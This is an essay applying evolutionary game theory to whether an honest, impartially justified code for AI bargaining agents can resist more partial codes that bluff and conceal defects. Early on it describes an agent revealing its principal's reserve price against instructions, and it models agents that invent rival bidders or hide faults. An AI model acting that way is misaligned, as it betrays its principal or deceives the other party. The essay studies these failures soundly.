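# Evolutionary stability of an impartial moral code against more partial codes

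## Moral codes, loyalty and competition between codes

A moral code is a set of rules for how an agent treats those it acts for and everybody else. Moral philosophers often judge a code by what would happen if everybody accepted it. Evolutionary game theorists study how behaviour spreads when more successful behaviour wins more followers, so they ask whether a code would persist once a few followers of a rival code appeared. The best code for everybody may still lose followers to one that favours its own side. Theorists of cooperation have worked on this problem for decades, and companies that write codes for AI agents now face it in practice.

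*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) uses the sale of a used car to show how an AI agent can fail its principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. The seller asks $15,000 but would accept $12,000, and she has an agent bargain for her, with instructions not to reveal the lower figure or how much she wants to sell. When a buyer asks for the lowest price she would take, the agent tells him. He then makes a final offer of $11,500, and the agent gives in and adds that she seems pretty motivated. If the buyer also sent an agent, from another developer, the two agents would settle the price, each under rules written by its developer. Those rules would determine whether the seller's agent may invent a rival bidder, whether it must mention a slipping gearbox, and whether the buyer's agent may pretend to be in a hurry.

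Companies already sell agents of roughly this sort. Pine AI, where Li works, has one that phones companies to dispute a customer's bills, and Google has one that phones small businesses to ask about prices. Developers have also begun to write down what such agents owe the other side. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the code for the company's Claude models, covers negotiations in which Claude acts for one person and another AI agent acts for somebody else. It limits Claude's loyalty to its own side by asking Claude to be "honest and considerate toward the other party", though Claude does not represent that party's interests.

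The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks instructions in a chain of command, with OpenAI's own rules first, then those of developers who build products on its models, then those of users. Nothing lower in the chain can override the top prohibitions, such as the one on causing direct physical harm. Within those limits developers get wide latitude, because OpenAI trusts that those who impose overly restrictive rules on their users will be "less competitive in an open market". This remark concerns a product's own users, but customers who leave a product because it restricts them may also leave one whose agent is too frank with the people they bargain against. Developers would then lose customers by following a rule that protects other people.

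The tests that researchers build could have the same effect. Li and Shi wrote a benchmark of 75 bargaining and messaging tasks on which conceding to the other side without permission counts as a failure. They score six kinds of failure, including betraying the confidences of third parties and refusing the principal's reasonable requests, so an agent cannot do well by refusing everything. None of the six covers deceiving the buyer. *Loyal Agents* (2026), which presents a way of training agents to guard a principal's private information, rests on the similar observation that an answer can be honest and useful to the other party and still cost the principal money. Both concerns are legitimate, since nobody would hire an agent that gave away the reserve price. But a developer who trained only against failures of loyalty would have no measure of how that loyalty harmed everyone else.

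### Two senses of "impartial"

Rule consequentialism is the moral theory that selects rules by the goodness of their consequences and counts an act as wrong when those rules forbid it. George Berkeley held an early version in 1712, on which the public good should guide us in framing the rules and the rules should guide our ordinary conduct. In its utilitarian form, the theory counts only people's welfare and gives equal benefits equal weight, whoever receives them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003), the standard version looks for the rules that it would be best for society to accept, though a few philosophers let the rules vary between small groups or even individuals. The theory therefore usually considers a single code that everybody or nearly everybody accepts (rule consequentialists disagree about how nearly), with no second code competing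 against it.

"Impartial code" can mean two things here. The first is a code that tells its followers to weigh everyone equally in each act. William Godwin defended something close to this in 1793. In an example that has persuaded few readers, he held that if you could save only one of two people from a burning house, a great public benefactor or your mother, you should save the benefactor. He asked what magic there was in the pronoun "my".

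An impartial code can also mean one that we choose for impartial reasons, because its general acceptance would be best when everybody's interests count equally. This impartially justified code may well tell you to save your mother. The two kinds of code also differ in the car sale. A code of Godwin's sort would require the seller's agent to reveal her lowest price whenever the buyer needed the money more than she did. An impartially justified code would probably let the agent keep that price private but forbid it to lie about the gearbox.

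In *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*, the philosopher Brad Hooker argues, mostly from human nature, that the best general code would include some loyalty. Moral education starts with small children, and bringing them to care about every stranger as much as about themselves would take enormous time and effort. It might succeed only by weakening their attachment to family and friends, leaving people with fairly weak concerns about everything. People are also bad at impartial calculation. Hooker notes that most people think the party that would do most for them personally would also be good for the whole country.

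Much of this may not carry over to software. A developer doesn't raise an agent from infancy, and it could be cheap to train one that cares equally about both sides of a sale. A different argument, from the political philosopher Robert Goodin, does carry over. *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (Goodin 1988) proposes that special duties, such as those of a doctor to a patient or a state to its citizens, are "distributed general duties". Everyone has duties to everyone, but some of the work goes better when particular people take particular shares of it. If a hundred bathers all swim out to one drowning swimmer, several people may drown, so the beach appoints a lifeguard. Hospital patients do better with a doctor each than with one *n*th of every doctor's attention, and a defendant does better with one lawyer throughout than with a new one at each hearing. Goodin argues that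 dividing the work helps because people specialise, nobody can master the facts of every case, and some procedures, like a trial, presuppose that each party has an advocate.

The second of these reasons fits the car sale well. The seller's agent knows what she would accept and how soon she needs the money, but it knows almost nothing about the buyer. If it tried to serve both, it would probably serve the buyer badly. So it makes sense for each agent to look after its own principal, and this justification doesn't depend on either principal mattering more.

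Goodin argues that this justification also limits the loyalty. A special duty gets all its moral force from general duties, so those can override it, at least at the margins or in exceptional circumstances. States owe their own citizens positive help that they do not ordinarily owe to foreigners, but they still wrong foreigners when they injure them. Pressing your own side's case as hard as you can serves everybody only if everybody has someone to press theirs. Goodin applies this condition to refugees, who have no state to speak for them and so become the responsibility of all states together, and notes that it holds equally for lawyers. If the car buyer has no agent, or a poor one, the seller's agent has less justification for pushing hard.

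### Parents who do worse by their children

Goodin shows how general loyalty can be good for everyone, but Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes cases in which it is bad for everyone, including the people it favours. In one, two parents cannot communicate, and each one's child faces two harms, one somewhat greater than the other. Each parent can save either his own child from the lesser harm or the other's child from the greater one. Each child is better off if its own parent protects it, whatever the other parent does. But if both parents protect their own, both children suffer the greater harm, when they would have suffered only the lesser if each parent had protected the other's child.

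A second version replaces the harms with benefits. In a third, each parent cares that the benefit comes from him, and each can either give his own child something now or enable the other parent to give more. The result is the same.

Parfit admits that two parents will rarely find themselves in this position, but versions with many people are common. Fishermen on an overfished lake can each feed their children a little better by taking more fish, whatever the others do, but if they all do this, all their children eat much worse. Parfit also has a version in which lawyers choose for two prisoners, who would both do worse if each looked after himself. If each lawyer gives priority to his own client, both clients do worse than if neither lawyer did. The two agents in the car sale are in very nearly the same position. As Parfit says, the trouble comes from giving priority, whether to oneself or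 to others.

Parfit calls a moral theory of this kind directly collectively self-defeating. By the definition Adams (1989) quotes, this means it is certain that if we all successfully follow the theory, we will thereby cause the aims it gives each of us to be worse achieved than if none of us had. Such cases are possible when the theory gives different people different aims, as ordinary morality gives parents the aim of looking after their own children, when how well each person achieves their aims depends partly on what others do, and when nobody's choice influences anybody else's. Repeated dealings between the same parties can avoid the problem because the last condition then no longer holds.

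Goodin also uses the example of lawyers, but to argue for the opposing view, though the two philosophers disagree less than this suggests. A client benefits from a lawyer who knows the case and cares about the outcome. But both clients lose when their lawyers are loyal enough to make moves that help their own client a little and harm the other a lot. An impartially justified code would be designed to allow the first kind of loyalty and rule out the second. It is hard to say in advance exactly where the line falls, and it surely differs between a criminal trial and a used-car sale.

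Parfit's own remedy is to revise ordinary morality. Where it is self-defeating, we should all ideally do whatever would better achieve everyone's aims, so the parents should each save the other's child. This principle ceases to apply if some people fail to do their part, and he thinks it natural to add that each person should refrain from favouring his own provided that enough others do too. The revised morality covers what the parents should do together, but each parent's own child would still be safer if he did not do his part.

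### The two-code example

Suppose there are only two codes. "Impartial" agents follow the impartially justified code. They work for their principals, but they tell the truth about the gearbox and don't invent rival bidders. "Partial" agents follow a code that gives their own principal or maker more weight than the impartially justified code allows, and they bluff and conceal whenever it helps. Two agents meet once. In each cell of the table, the first number is the gain to this agent's principal and the second is the gain to the other principal.

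| | The other agent is impartial | The other agent is partial |
|---|---|---|
| **This agent is impartial** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **This agent is partial** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

When both agents are impartial, the deal goes through quickly at a price that reflects the car's real condition, and each principal gains 3. When both are partial, some good deals collapse and the rest need costly checking, so each principal gains 1. When a partial agent meets an impartial one, the partial agent's principal gains 4 and the other gains 0.

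In each column, a partial agent gets more than an impartial one would, 4 instead of 3 against an impartial agent and 1 instead of 0 against a partial one. Being partial therefore strictly dominates being impartial, which means it does better whatever the other agent does. But being impartial always lowers the gain of the agent's own principal by 1 and raises the other principal's by 3, so the two principals' total gain is 6 when both agents are impartial, 4 when one is, and 2 when neither is.

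This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which the two parties do best together if both cooperate, but each does better by defecting whatever the other does. The name comes from a story in which the police question two partners in crime separately and offer each a deal for testifying against the other. Harms and Skyrms (2007) point out in *Evolution of Moral Norms* that the game is not specifically about prisoners and that no particular payoffs define it. Their table has a 2 where this one has a 1, but the logic is the same.

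A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no party would do better by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. If both agents are impartial, either side could switch and get 4 instead of 3. If only one agent is impartial, its side could switch and get 1 instead of 0. If both are partial, a side that switched would drop from 1 to 0. Universal partiality is therefore the only equilibrium, and it leaves each side with 1, when both would have had 3 under universal impartiality.

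The payoff numbers are assumptions. Harms and Skyrms note that when behaviour spreads by culture and not by genes, payoffs should represent whatever makes people imitate one behaviour over another. For AI agents, a natural candidate is how well their principals do, since customers would presumably move to agents that get them better deals, and developers would notice.

How much an agent gains from partiality is also an open question. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for a week in December 2025, without human intervention once bargaining began. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Some people had told their agents to bargain hard. After adjusting for the higher asking prices these people had set, Anthropic found that hard bargaining had no statistically significant effect on what sellers received,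 and hard-bargaining buyers did not pay less either. But in parallel runs that gave some people a weaker model, the stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and bought it for $2.45 less, compared with a median price of $12.

That is weak evidence against the 4 in the table, because the traders were colleagues in a friendly market and an instruction to open with a low offer is much milder than a code that permits deceit. The gap between the models bears more directly on Goodin's condition, since everybody had an advocate but some had a worse one. The people with the weaker model mostly did not notice, and rated their deals about as fair as the others did (4.06 against 4.05 on a seven-point scale where 4 is fair). Customers who cannot tell how well an agent served them will not reliably switch to a better one, though a developer with records of thousands of deals could identify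 the better agent and choose it.

Suppose the table is nonetheless roughly right. A developer who cared only about its own customers would vote for the impartial code if the industry were choosing one code for every agent, because the payoff is 3 when all agents are impartial and 1 when all are partial. But it would choose the partial code if it were choosing for its own agent alone. Parfit makes the same point about self-interest, arguing that self-interested people voting on which code schools should teach would vote against teaching self-interest.

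Suppose nearly every agent follows the better code and one developer releases a more partial agent. The table alone suggests that the newcomer will spread, but it omits, among other things, whom agents meet, whether they meet again, and which rivals developers copy. If the better code would not last, there are two answers to whether that matters morally. One is that it doesn't, because general restraint would still be better for everyone, and the fact that somebody can profit by breaking a code does not make it a worse morality. The other is that it does, because a rule consequentialist recommends a code for the good it would do once people had accepted it, and a code that its followers soon abandon will not do that good for long.

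## What it means for a code to resist invasion

To find out whether a partial code would spread, we have to compare how it and the impartial code do while the partial code is still rare. John Maynard Smith and George Price devised a test for this in 1973 to explain why animals seldom use their most dangerous weapons on members of their own species. Biologists had mostly answered that unrestrained fighting would be bad for the species, but Maynard Smith and Price looked for an explanation in which selection acts only on individuals.

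An evolutionarily stable strategy, in Maynard Smith's later wording as quoted by Cressman and Apaloo (2016), is one that no mutant could invade under natural selection once the whole population had adopted it. A strategy is any rule of behaviour, so a moral code can be one, and *Partial Compliance* (Jiborn 2007) applies the test to moral norms. Its "mutants" are people who experiment with a new rule, which then gains or loses followers according to how well it serves them.

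### The two conditions

Write u(A, B) for the average payoff to an agent that follows code A when it meets an agent that follows code B. Code I is evolutionarily stable if, for every rival code J:

1. u(I, I) ≥ u(J, I), and
2. if u(I, I) = u(J, I), then u(I, J) > u(J, J).

Condition 1 means that no newcomer does better against followers of the established code than those followers do against each other. A lone newcomer meets only those followers, so it gains nothing by being different. Condition 2 applies when a newcomer does as well against followers of the established code as they do against each other. Those followers must then do better against newcomers than newcomers do against each other.

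Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, explains why the second condition matters only after a tie. Suppose a small share ε of the population follows J and everybody else follows I. The average payoffs are then:

- to I: (1 − ε) u(I, I) + ε u(I, J)
- to J: (1 − ε) u(J, I) + ε u(J, J)

When ε is tiny, nearly every meeting is with a follower of I, so the first term in each line determines which code does better. The rare meetings with J matter only if those two terms are equal. The calculation assumes a large population whose members meet at random and one rival code at a time, so it does not cover several developers releasing different partial codes at once.

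The established code does better while ε is small enough, so newcomers can grow only if their share exceeds some threshold, called the invasion barrier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives a 1979 theorem by Hofbauer and colleagues that a strategy is evolutionarily stable exactly when it has a barrier above zero that holds against every rival.

In the two-code example, the impartial code fails condition 1 (3 against a newcomer's 4) and the partial code passes (1 against 0).

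The impartial code also does worse than the partial code when only some agents are impartial. Let p be the share of agents that are impartial. An impartial agent gets 3 with probability p and 0 otherwise, which averages 3p. A partial agent gets 4 with probability p and 1 otherwise, which averages 4p + (1 − p) = 3p + 1. The partial agent averages 1 more at every value of p, so the impartial code has no invasion barrier and a single partial agent is enough to start its decline.

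Skyrms (2007), in *Evolution and the Social Contract*, points out that in any Prisoner's Dilemma with random pairing in a large population, the dominant strategy must do better on average, because both types of agent meet the same mix of partners. He argues that every model in which cooperation survives either uses a different game or drops random pairing.

### Nash equilibrium, neutral stability and being best

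Condition 1 alone requires only that everyone following I is a Nash equilibrium, which is too weak to rule out invasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why with a game in which two followers of a new strategy get 2 each when they meet, and every other pairing gives both sides 1. In the car sale, suppose two agents can exchange a signed record of what each has disclosed, which is worth an extra 1 to each side but only if both take part. If no agent offers a record, one that starts to offer it neither gains nor loses. But once there are two such agents, they will sometimes meet and do better than everybody else. A population without records is therefore in Nash equilibrium but still open to invasion, which is desirable in this case because the invading code is better.

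Evolutionary stability is a stricter condition than Nash equilibrium but a looser one than *strict* Nash equilibrium, in which anybody who switches alone does worse. A strategy that meets the strict standard is always evolutionarily stable. Some games have no evolutionarily stable strategy. Maynard Smith reports that a game with two pure strategies always has at least one, but a game with three may have none, and that in a computer simulation of one such game the population cycled without settling.

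Neutral stability is slightly weaker than evolutionary stability. It replaces "greater than" in condition 2 with "at least as great as", so no rival does better than the established code but some may do equally well. For instance, two codes might differ only in how they treat liars. In a market with no liars, they would produce the same behaviour and the same payoffs, so selection would favour neither. The share of each could then change by chance, which is called neutral drift. Harms and Skyrms note that tit-for-tat, the best-known cooperative strategy for repeated games, is only neutrally stable. Bomze and Weibull (1995) say in *Does Neutral Stability Imply Lyapunov Stability* that many games that interest economists have no evolutionarily stable strategies. They add that when agents meet in pairs and successful strategies grow in proportion to their success, a population that starts near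 a neutrally stable strategy stays near it, though it need not return to it.

Each of these notions differs from being the best code if everybody followed it. To find the best universal code, we compare u(I, I) with u(J, J), which are 3 and 1 in the two-code example. To test for stability, we first compare u(I, I) with u(J, I), which are 3 and 4. A rule consequentialist who looks only at universal acceptance never uses the 4, because it arises only when agents with different codes meet. The test for stability does not measure how badly everybody would do after a successful invasion.

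### How fast the better code collapses

The conditions tell us whether a code can hold out but not how quickly it would give way. For that we need a rule for how shares change. The standard one is the replicator equation, which Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker published in 1978. Each strategy's share grows in percentage terms at a rate equal to its own payoff minus the average payoff in the population. For the impartial code, with payoff f and population average m, this is

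dp/dt = p (f − m).

The equation came from biology, but imitation leads to it too, as Sandholm, in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, shows. Suppose that each developer reviews its code from time to time. It picks another developer at random, and if that one is doing better it copies the other's code with a probability proportional to the difference in payoffs. In the two-code example, impartial developers compare themselves with partial ones at a rate proportional to p(1 − p), and the difference is always 1. Nobody ever switches the other way, since an impartial developer is never ahead. So the equation becomes

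dp/dt = −p(1 − p).

The solution is simplest in terms of the odds p/(1 − p), the number of impartial agents for each partial one. The odds shrink by a factor of e in each unit of time, so after time *t* they are the starting odds multiplied by e^(−t). If 99% of agents are impartial at the start, the odds are 99. They reach 1, an even split, when e^t = 99, which takes ln 99 ≈ 4.6 units of time.

| Time | Impartial share | Payoff to impartial agents | Payoff to partial agents | Average payoff |
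|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 2.97 | 3.97 | 2.98 |
| 2.4 | 90% | 2.70 | 3.70 | 2.80 |
| 4.6 | 50% | 1.50 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| 6.8 | 10% | 0.30 | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| 9.2 | 1% | 0.03 | 1.03 | 1.02 |

The average payoff is p × 3p + (1 − p)(3p + 1) = 1 + 2p, so it falls as the impartial share p shrinks. The decline starts slowly, because the partial share takes more than half of the first 4.6 units of time to rise from 1% to 10%, and the average payoff barely changes in that period. Partial agents begin with nearly 4 but get less than 3 once the impartial share drops below two thirds, at about time 3.9. From then on, even the principals of partial agents are worse off than everybody was under the impartial code. Still, no single developer of partial agents gains by switching back, because an impartial agent would get 1 less.

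The unit of time depends on how often developers review their codes and how strongly they react to differences, neither of which the model specifies. The size of the advantage matters just as much. If being partial were worth only 0.1 more, not 1 more, the fall from 99% to 50% would take 46 units. Anthropic's Project Deal gave weak evidence that the advantage could be small.

People also don't always copy success. In *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026), Zheng, Ou and colleagues cite experiments in which imitation explains about 62% of strategic choices, and recent ones in which people often responded to what others did rather than what they earned. If developers copied whatever was most common, a rare partial code would stay rare even though it had a higher payoff.

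Under the replicator equation, agents change codes only by imitation. Nobody can copy a code that nobody uses, so a population in which every agent is impartial stays that way forever. But Ethan Akin proved in 1980 that if every strategy is present at the start, in however small a share, the equation drives the share of any strictly dominated strategy towards zero. The impartial code's share therefore falls towards zero once any agents adopt the more partial code that strictly dominates it.

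### A better code with a barrier

The outlook changes if defecting against a cooperator no longer pays. The usual example is the Stag Hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag if both go after it, and either can catch a hare alone. Harms and Skyrms give it these payoffs:

| | The other hunts stag | The other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **This hunter hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **This hunter hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

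Something similar could happen in the car sale. Suppose a guarded agent believes nothing and has everything inspected, which gets its principal 3 whoever is on the other side. Two frank agents can skip the inspections and get 4 each. A frank agent that meets a guarded one wastes its effort on a deal that falls through and gets 0. In this version the guarded agent exploits nobody, and its only advantage is that it takes no risk.

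Frankness is now evolutionarily stable, because a frank agent gets 4 against another frank agent and a guarded newcomer gets 3. The guarded code is also stable, because guarded agents get 3 against each other and a frank newcomer gets 0. As Maynard Smith observed, a game can have more than one evolutionarily stable strategy, and which one a population reaches then depends on its initial mix of strategies.

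If a share q of agents are frank, a frank agent averages 4q and a guarded one always gets 3, so frankness does better when q is above three quarters. At 80% frank, frank agents get 3.2 and their share climbs back towards 100%. At 70%, they get 2.8 and their share falls to zero. The frank code therefore has an invasion barrier of one quarter. Imitation restores the code after smaller defections, but eliminates it once more than a quarter of agents have defected. During the collapse, the average payoff drops as low as 2.4, below the final payoff of 3, because many of the remaining frank agents get nothing.

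### Why continual mistakes favour the worse outcome

Game theorists call the outcome in which all hunters hunt stag payoff dominant, because everybody would prefer it. Hare hunting is risk dominant, because a hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to do either expects 3 from hunting hare and only 2 from hunting stag. In a symmetric game with two strategies, each of them a strict equilibrium, the risk-dominant strategy has the larger invasion barrier. The barrier is three quarters for hare hunting and a quarter for stag hunting.

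The better code is not always the riskier one. Stag hunting, the better outcome, is risk dominant whenever a stag is worth more than twice as much to each hunter as a hare. If a stag is worth 4 and a hare 1, for example, stag hunting would have an invasion barrier of three quarters. Whether a good code is fragile in this way depends on how much more it offers than the safe alternative.

Risk dominance matters because disturbances recur. The test for evolutionary stability covers only a single small invasion, with no further shocks while selection acts. Foster and Young (1990) objected that this misses the long-run effect of repeated random shocks, and they defined stochastic stability to capture it. Roughly, a state is stochastically stable if the population still spends a substantial part of its time there in the very long run, however rare the shocks become.

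Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, developed a similar notion for a finite number of players, any of whom may switch strategies by mistake in any period. Selection usually corrects the mistakes, but occasionally enough of them coincide to move the population from one equilibrium to another. In a Stag Hunt like this one, the risk-dominant outcome prevails in the long run, because it takes fewer mistakes to reach than to leave. Harms and Skyrms accordingly give hare hunting as the stochastically stable outcome.

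Suppose 100 developers each have a one-in-ten chance in every round of trying the other code by mistake, and otherwise choose whichever code did best in the round before. The chance that more than a quarter abandon the frank code at once is about one in 240,000. The chance that more than three quarters abandon the guarded code at once is smaller by a factor of more than 10^48. The industry would eventually leave the frank code, which gives the better outcome, and in practice would never return to it. Sandholm computed that in a Stag Hunt where a stag is worth 3 and a hare 2, such a population of 100 agents with a 10% rate of random choices spends nearly all of its time in states where at least 88 of them hunt hare.

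It is less clear how much this should worry a developer. With an error rate of 5% instead of 10%, the chance of losing the frank code in any one round drops to about one in 360 billion, so the long run may be longer than any industry will last, though the wait is much shorter with only a handful of developers. The result also depends on what causes the mistakes. In a variant by Sandholm, a hare is worth 2 and the payoff from hunting stag rises with the square of the share of stag hunters, up to 7. If all mistakes are equally likely, whatever the loss, the population again spends nearly all of its time hunting hare. But if mistakes with larger losses are rarer, it spends virtually all of its time with all 100 agents hunting stag, because a hunter who wrongly gives up on stag when everybody else hunts it loses 5, while one who wrongly hunts stag among hare hunters loses only 2. Developers presumably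 do think harder about a change that would lose them a lot, which gives some reason to prefer the second assumption.

Noise does not help the impartial code in this way in the two-code example. Universal partiality is the only equilibrium there, so random mistakes cannot move the population to a better one.

### Best or not, stable or not

A code can be optimal, meaning best if everybody follows it, and it can be stable, but neither property guarantees the other. They go together in an easy case that Skyrms calls the Prisoner's Delight. Two tired fishermen sit one behind the other in a boat, each with his own pair of oars, and a hot dinner is waiting across the lake. Each would rather row whether or not the other does, because rowing gets him home faster. A fisherman who rows gets 3 instead of 2 if the other rows, and 1 instead of 0 if the other doesn't. Cooperation is therefore both the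 best universal rule and the only stable one. A rule that agents should answer messages promptly may be similar, since a slow agent also loses deals for its own side.

The impartial code in the two-code example is optimal, but only the partial code is stable. Maynard Smith found a more extreme case of a stable but wasteful strategy in contests where two animals display at each other until one gives up. The winner gets the prize, but both lose from the time they spend. No fixed waiting time is stable, because a rival who waits slightly longer would win. Waiting for a random time is stable, but on average the two contestants together then lose as much by waiting as the prize is worth, and neither gains. Both would do far better on average if they tossed a coin for the prize. Two agents that each hold out for the other to concede on price could similarly cost their principals about as much in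 delay as the concession is worth.

A code can also be neither optimal nor stable. In the Hawk–Dove game, with payoffs that Skyrms uses, two Hawks fight and get 0 each, two Doves share and get 2 each, and when a Hawk meets a Dove the Hawk gets 3 and the Dove 1. Suppose every developer orders its agents never to concede, as a Hawk would. No deals go through and everybody gets 0, whereas everybody would get 2 if all the agents were willing to concede. The order isn't stable either, because an agent that gives way gets 1 against those that never do. Such agents would spread until they made up half of the population, since beyond that point Hawks do better. The average payoff at that point would be 1.5.

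## How codes spread when a few developers copy the most successful rival

In biology, a strategy spreads because the animals that follow it leave more offspring. The same mathematics describes developers who copy each other's codes only if the codes differ, the developers can see which ones do well, and they tend to switch to those. Copying must also be fairly accurate, because a code that changes each time a developer adopts it cannot become common.

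Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, compare the differing codes of four large developers. OpenAI and Anthropic both combine fixed rules with behaviour that customers can adjust. Google lets those who build on its Gemini models choose how strictly to filter harassment or sexual content, but always blocks certain core harms. xAI puts more weight on user control, within legal and safety limits. Most of these differences concern what a model refuses to do, so we can infer little from them about how hard an agent bargains or what it tells the other side, which matter more in the car sale.

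### Which ways of copying lead to the replicator equation

Developers could copy any rival who is ahead, or copy more readily the further ahead the rival is. The economist Karl Schlag asked which rule an individual should prefer in his 1996 working paper *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, later published as a journal article in 1998. He imagined people who repeatedly choose among actions with uncertain payoffs. After each round, a person sees what one other person did and earned, and then forgets all earlier rounds. Schlag looked for rules that never lower expected payoffs from one round to the next, whatever the odds attached to each action.

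He proved that under any such rule, people switch only by copying the person they observed. The best rule is to copy only someone who did better, with a probability proportional to how much better they did. Sandholm derives the replicator equation from this rule. If everybody uses it and observes others at random, a large population approximately follows a discrete-time version of that equation.

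Copying anybody who did better fails Schlag's test because it ignores the size of the gap. Suppose payoffs run from 0 to 10. A cautious bargaining style always earns 2, while a bold one earns 10 in 40% of deals and nothing in the rest, so it averages 4. The bold style loses 60% of comparisons, so people who copy whoever did better will drift towards the cautious style, which earns half as much on average. Under the proportional rule, a bold bargainer who loses by 2 switches with probability 0.2, while a cautious one who loses by 8 switches with probability 0.8. The flow towards the bold style is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, against 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 the other way, so the better style spreads.

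Other imitation rules lead to other equations. *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (2024) covers the popular Fermi rule, in which a noise setting determines how much payoffs affect the decision to switch. Because the chance of switching is not proportional to the payoff gap, the rule does not produce the replicator equation even in an infinite population.

In the two-code example, the industry ends up partial whether developers follow Schlag's proportional rule or copy anybody who did better. The choice of rule affects only the speed. When nearly everybody is impartial, an impartial developer that compares one of its deals with one of a partial rival's will almost always find that it earned 3 and the rival earned 4. Payoffs run from 0 to 4, so under Schlag's rule it switches with a probability of about a quarter. A developer that copied anybody who did better would switch almost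 at once.

Schlag's guarantee does not rule out that outcome. His rule never lowers expected payoffs when each action has a fixed payoff distribution, but the payoff to a bargaining code depends on which codes other agents follow. When Schlag extended the model to people who meet in pairs to play a game, the rule moved them towards whatever does better against the current mix. In the two-code example, each such step benefits the developer that takes it, but together the steps lower everyone's payoff from 3 to 1.

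### When there are only a few developers

These results concern large populations, but only a few companies make the most capable agents. Suppose there are N developers of equal size. Each developer's agents meet those of every other developer equally often, but agents from the same developer never meet. All the developers have impartial codes until one switches to a partial code.

The partial developer's agents now meet only impartial agents, so they average 4. An impartial developer has N − 1 rivals, of which N − 2 are impartial and one is partial, so its agents average 3(N − 2)/(N − 1). The partial developer's lead is therefore

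4 − 3(N − 2)/(N − 1) = (N + 2)/(N − 1).

| Developers | Payoff to the partial developer | Payoff to each impartial developer | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| 5 | 4 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| 20 | 4 | 2.84 | 1.16 |
| 100 | 4 | 2.97 | 1.03 |

As N grows, the lead approaches 1, its value in the large population. The lead stays the same as more developers switch. If k developers are partial, a partial developer averages (4(N − k) + k − 1)/(N − 1) and an impartial one averages 3(N − k − 1)/(N − 1), so the difference is still (N + 2)/(N − 1).

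The lead equals 1 + 3/(N − 1). The 1 is the developer's own gain from switching, from 3 to 4. The other term is the loss to each impartial rival, because one in every N − 1 of its meetings now brings 0 instead of 3. With five developers, this loss of 0.75 makes up over 40% of the lead. (If each developer's agents also met each other, in proportion to their numbers, the lead would be exactly 1 at any N.)

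So in a small market a developer can pull ahead partly by making its rivals do worse. Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, generalised Maynard Smith's test to cover this. The new test compares what a newcomer earns with what the others earn once it is there, rather than with what it earned before. Schaffer found that in a finite population a player with an evolutionarily stable strategy behaves spitefully, acting to lower competitors' payoffs as well as to raise its own, and more so the smaller the population.

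When there are only a few developers, copying the most successful one can undo a code that would be safe in a large population. For example, the frank code in the Stag Hunt version of the car sale had an invasion barrier of one quarter. Suppose there are four developers and one turns guarded. Its payoff drops from 4 to 3, but each frank developer gets 4 from two rivals and 0 from the third, an average of 2.67. The guarded developer is ahead, so if the others copy the leader, they all become guarded. With five developers, the guarded one ties with the rest, and with six or more it falls behind, so copying restores the frank code.

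Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010) restate Schaffer's idea for two players in *Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games*. They replace each player's payoff with the difference between it and the opponent's, then look for stable choices in the resulting zero-sum game. In the two-code example, a partial developer leads an impartial one by 4, and the difference is 0 when both use the same code. Relative payoffs therefore don't show the loss when both developers switch from impartial to partial and their payoffs fall from 3 to 1.

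### Firms that copy their way to zero profit

The best-known result about copying in small markets concerns firms that sell the same good and choose how much to produce, with the price falling as total output rises. Vega Redondo (1996), in *The evolution of walrasian behavior*, published as an article in 1997, assumed that such firms tend to copy successful behaviour and occasionally experiment. In the long run they all produce so much that the price equals the cost of making one more unit, and they make no profit.

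For example, suppose three firms sell at a price of 120 minus their total output, and production costs nothing. If each firm makes 20 units, the price is 60 and each earns 1,200. A firm that goes up to 21 lowers the price to 59 and earns 1,239, while the others earn 1,180, so they copy it. Once each makes 30 units and earns 900, no firm can gain by changing its output alone. But if one of them tries 31, it earns 899 and the others earn 870. Its profit has fallen slightly but is still the highest, so the others copy it again. They stop only at 40 units each, when the price is zero. A firm that cut back to 39 would earn 39 and the others 40, so nobody would follow.

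| Output of each firm | Price | Profit of each firm | Buyers' total gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 1,200 | 1,800 | 5,400 |
| 30 | 30 | 900 | 4,050 | 6,750 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 7,200 | 7,200 |

The buyers' gain is the difference between the most they would have paid and what they did pay. Economists who study these games usually leave it out. Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2013), in *From Imitation to Collusion*, note that consumers do not count as players, so the "efficient" outcome is the one with the highest joint profit. That outcome is the worst of the three in the table from an impartial point of view. Here, copying the most successful firm ruins the firms, but everyone else gains more than the firms lose.

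In the two-code example, the same habit of copying cuts the total gain from 6 per meeting to 2. Whether copying commercially successful codes is good overall depends on who bears the losses when those codes spread. In the quantity game, the sellers lose less than their customers gain. The losses in the two-code example fall on the principals on both sides.

Partial codes can do worse damage to welfare in a case where developers never notice any harm. Suppose the car buyer bargains in person and is no developer's customer. A partial agent that hides the gearbox fault earns its seller 4 instead of 3 and leaves the buyer with 0 instead of 3, so the total gain from each sale falls from 6 to 4. But if all developers adopt the partial code, all their customers get 4, and no developer has a commercial reason to go back. In the contest between two agents, a developer can at least regret the outcome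 for its own customers' sake. Goodin's argument also gives the agent the weakest excuse for pushing hard when the buyer has no agent.

### How well the model fits AI developers

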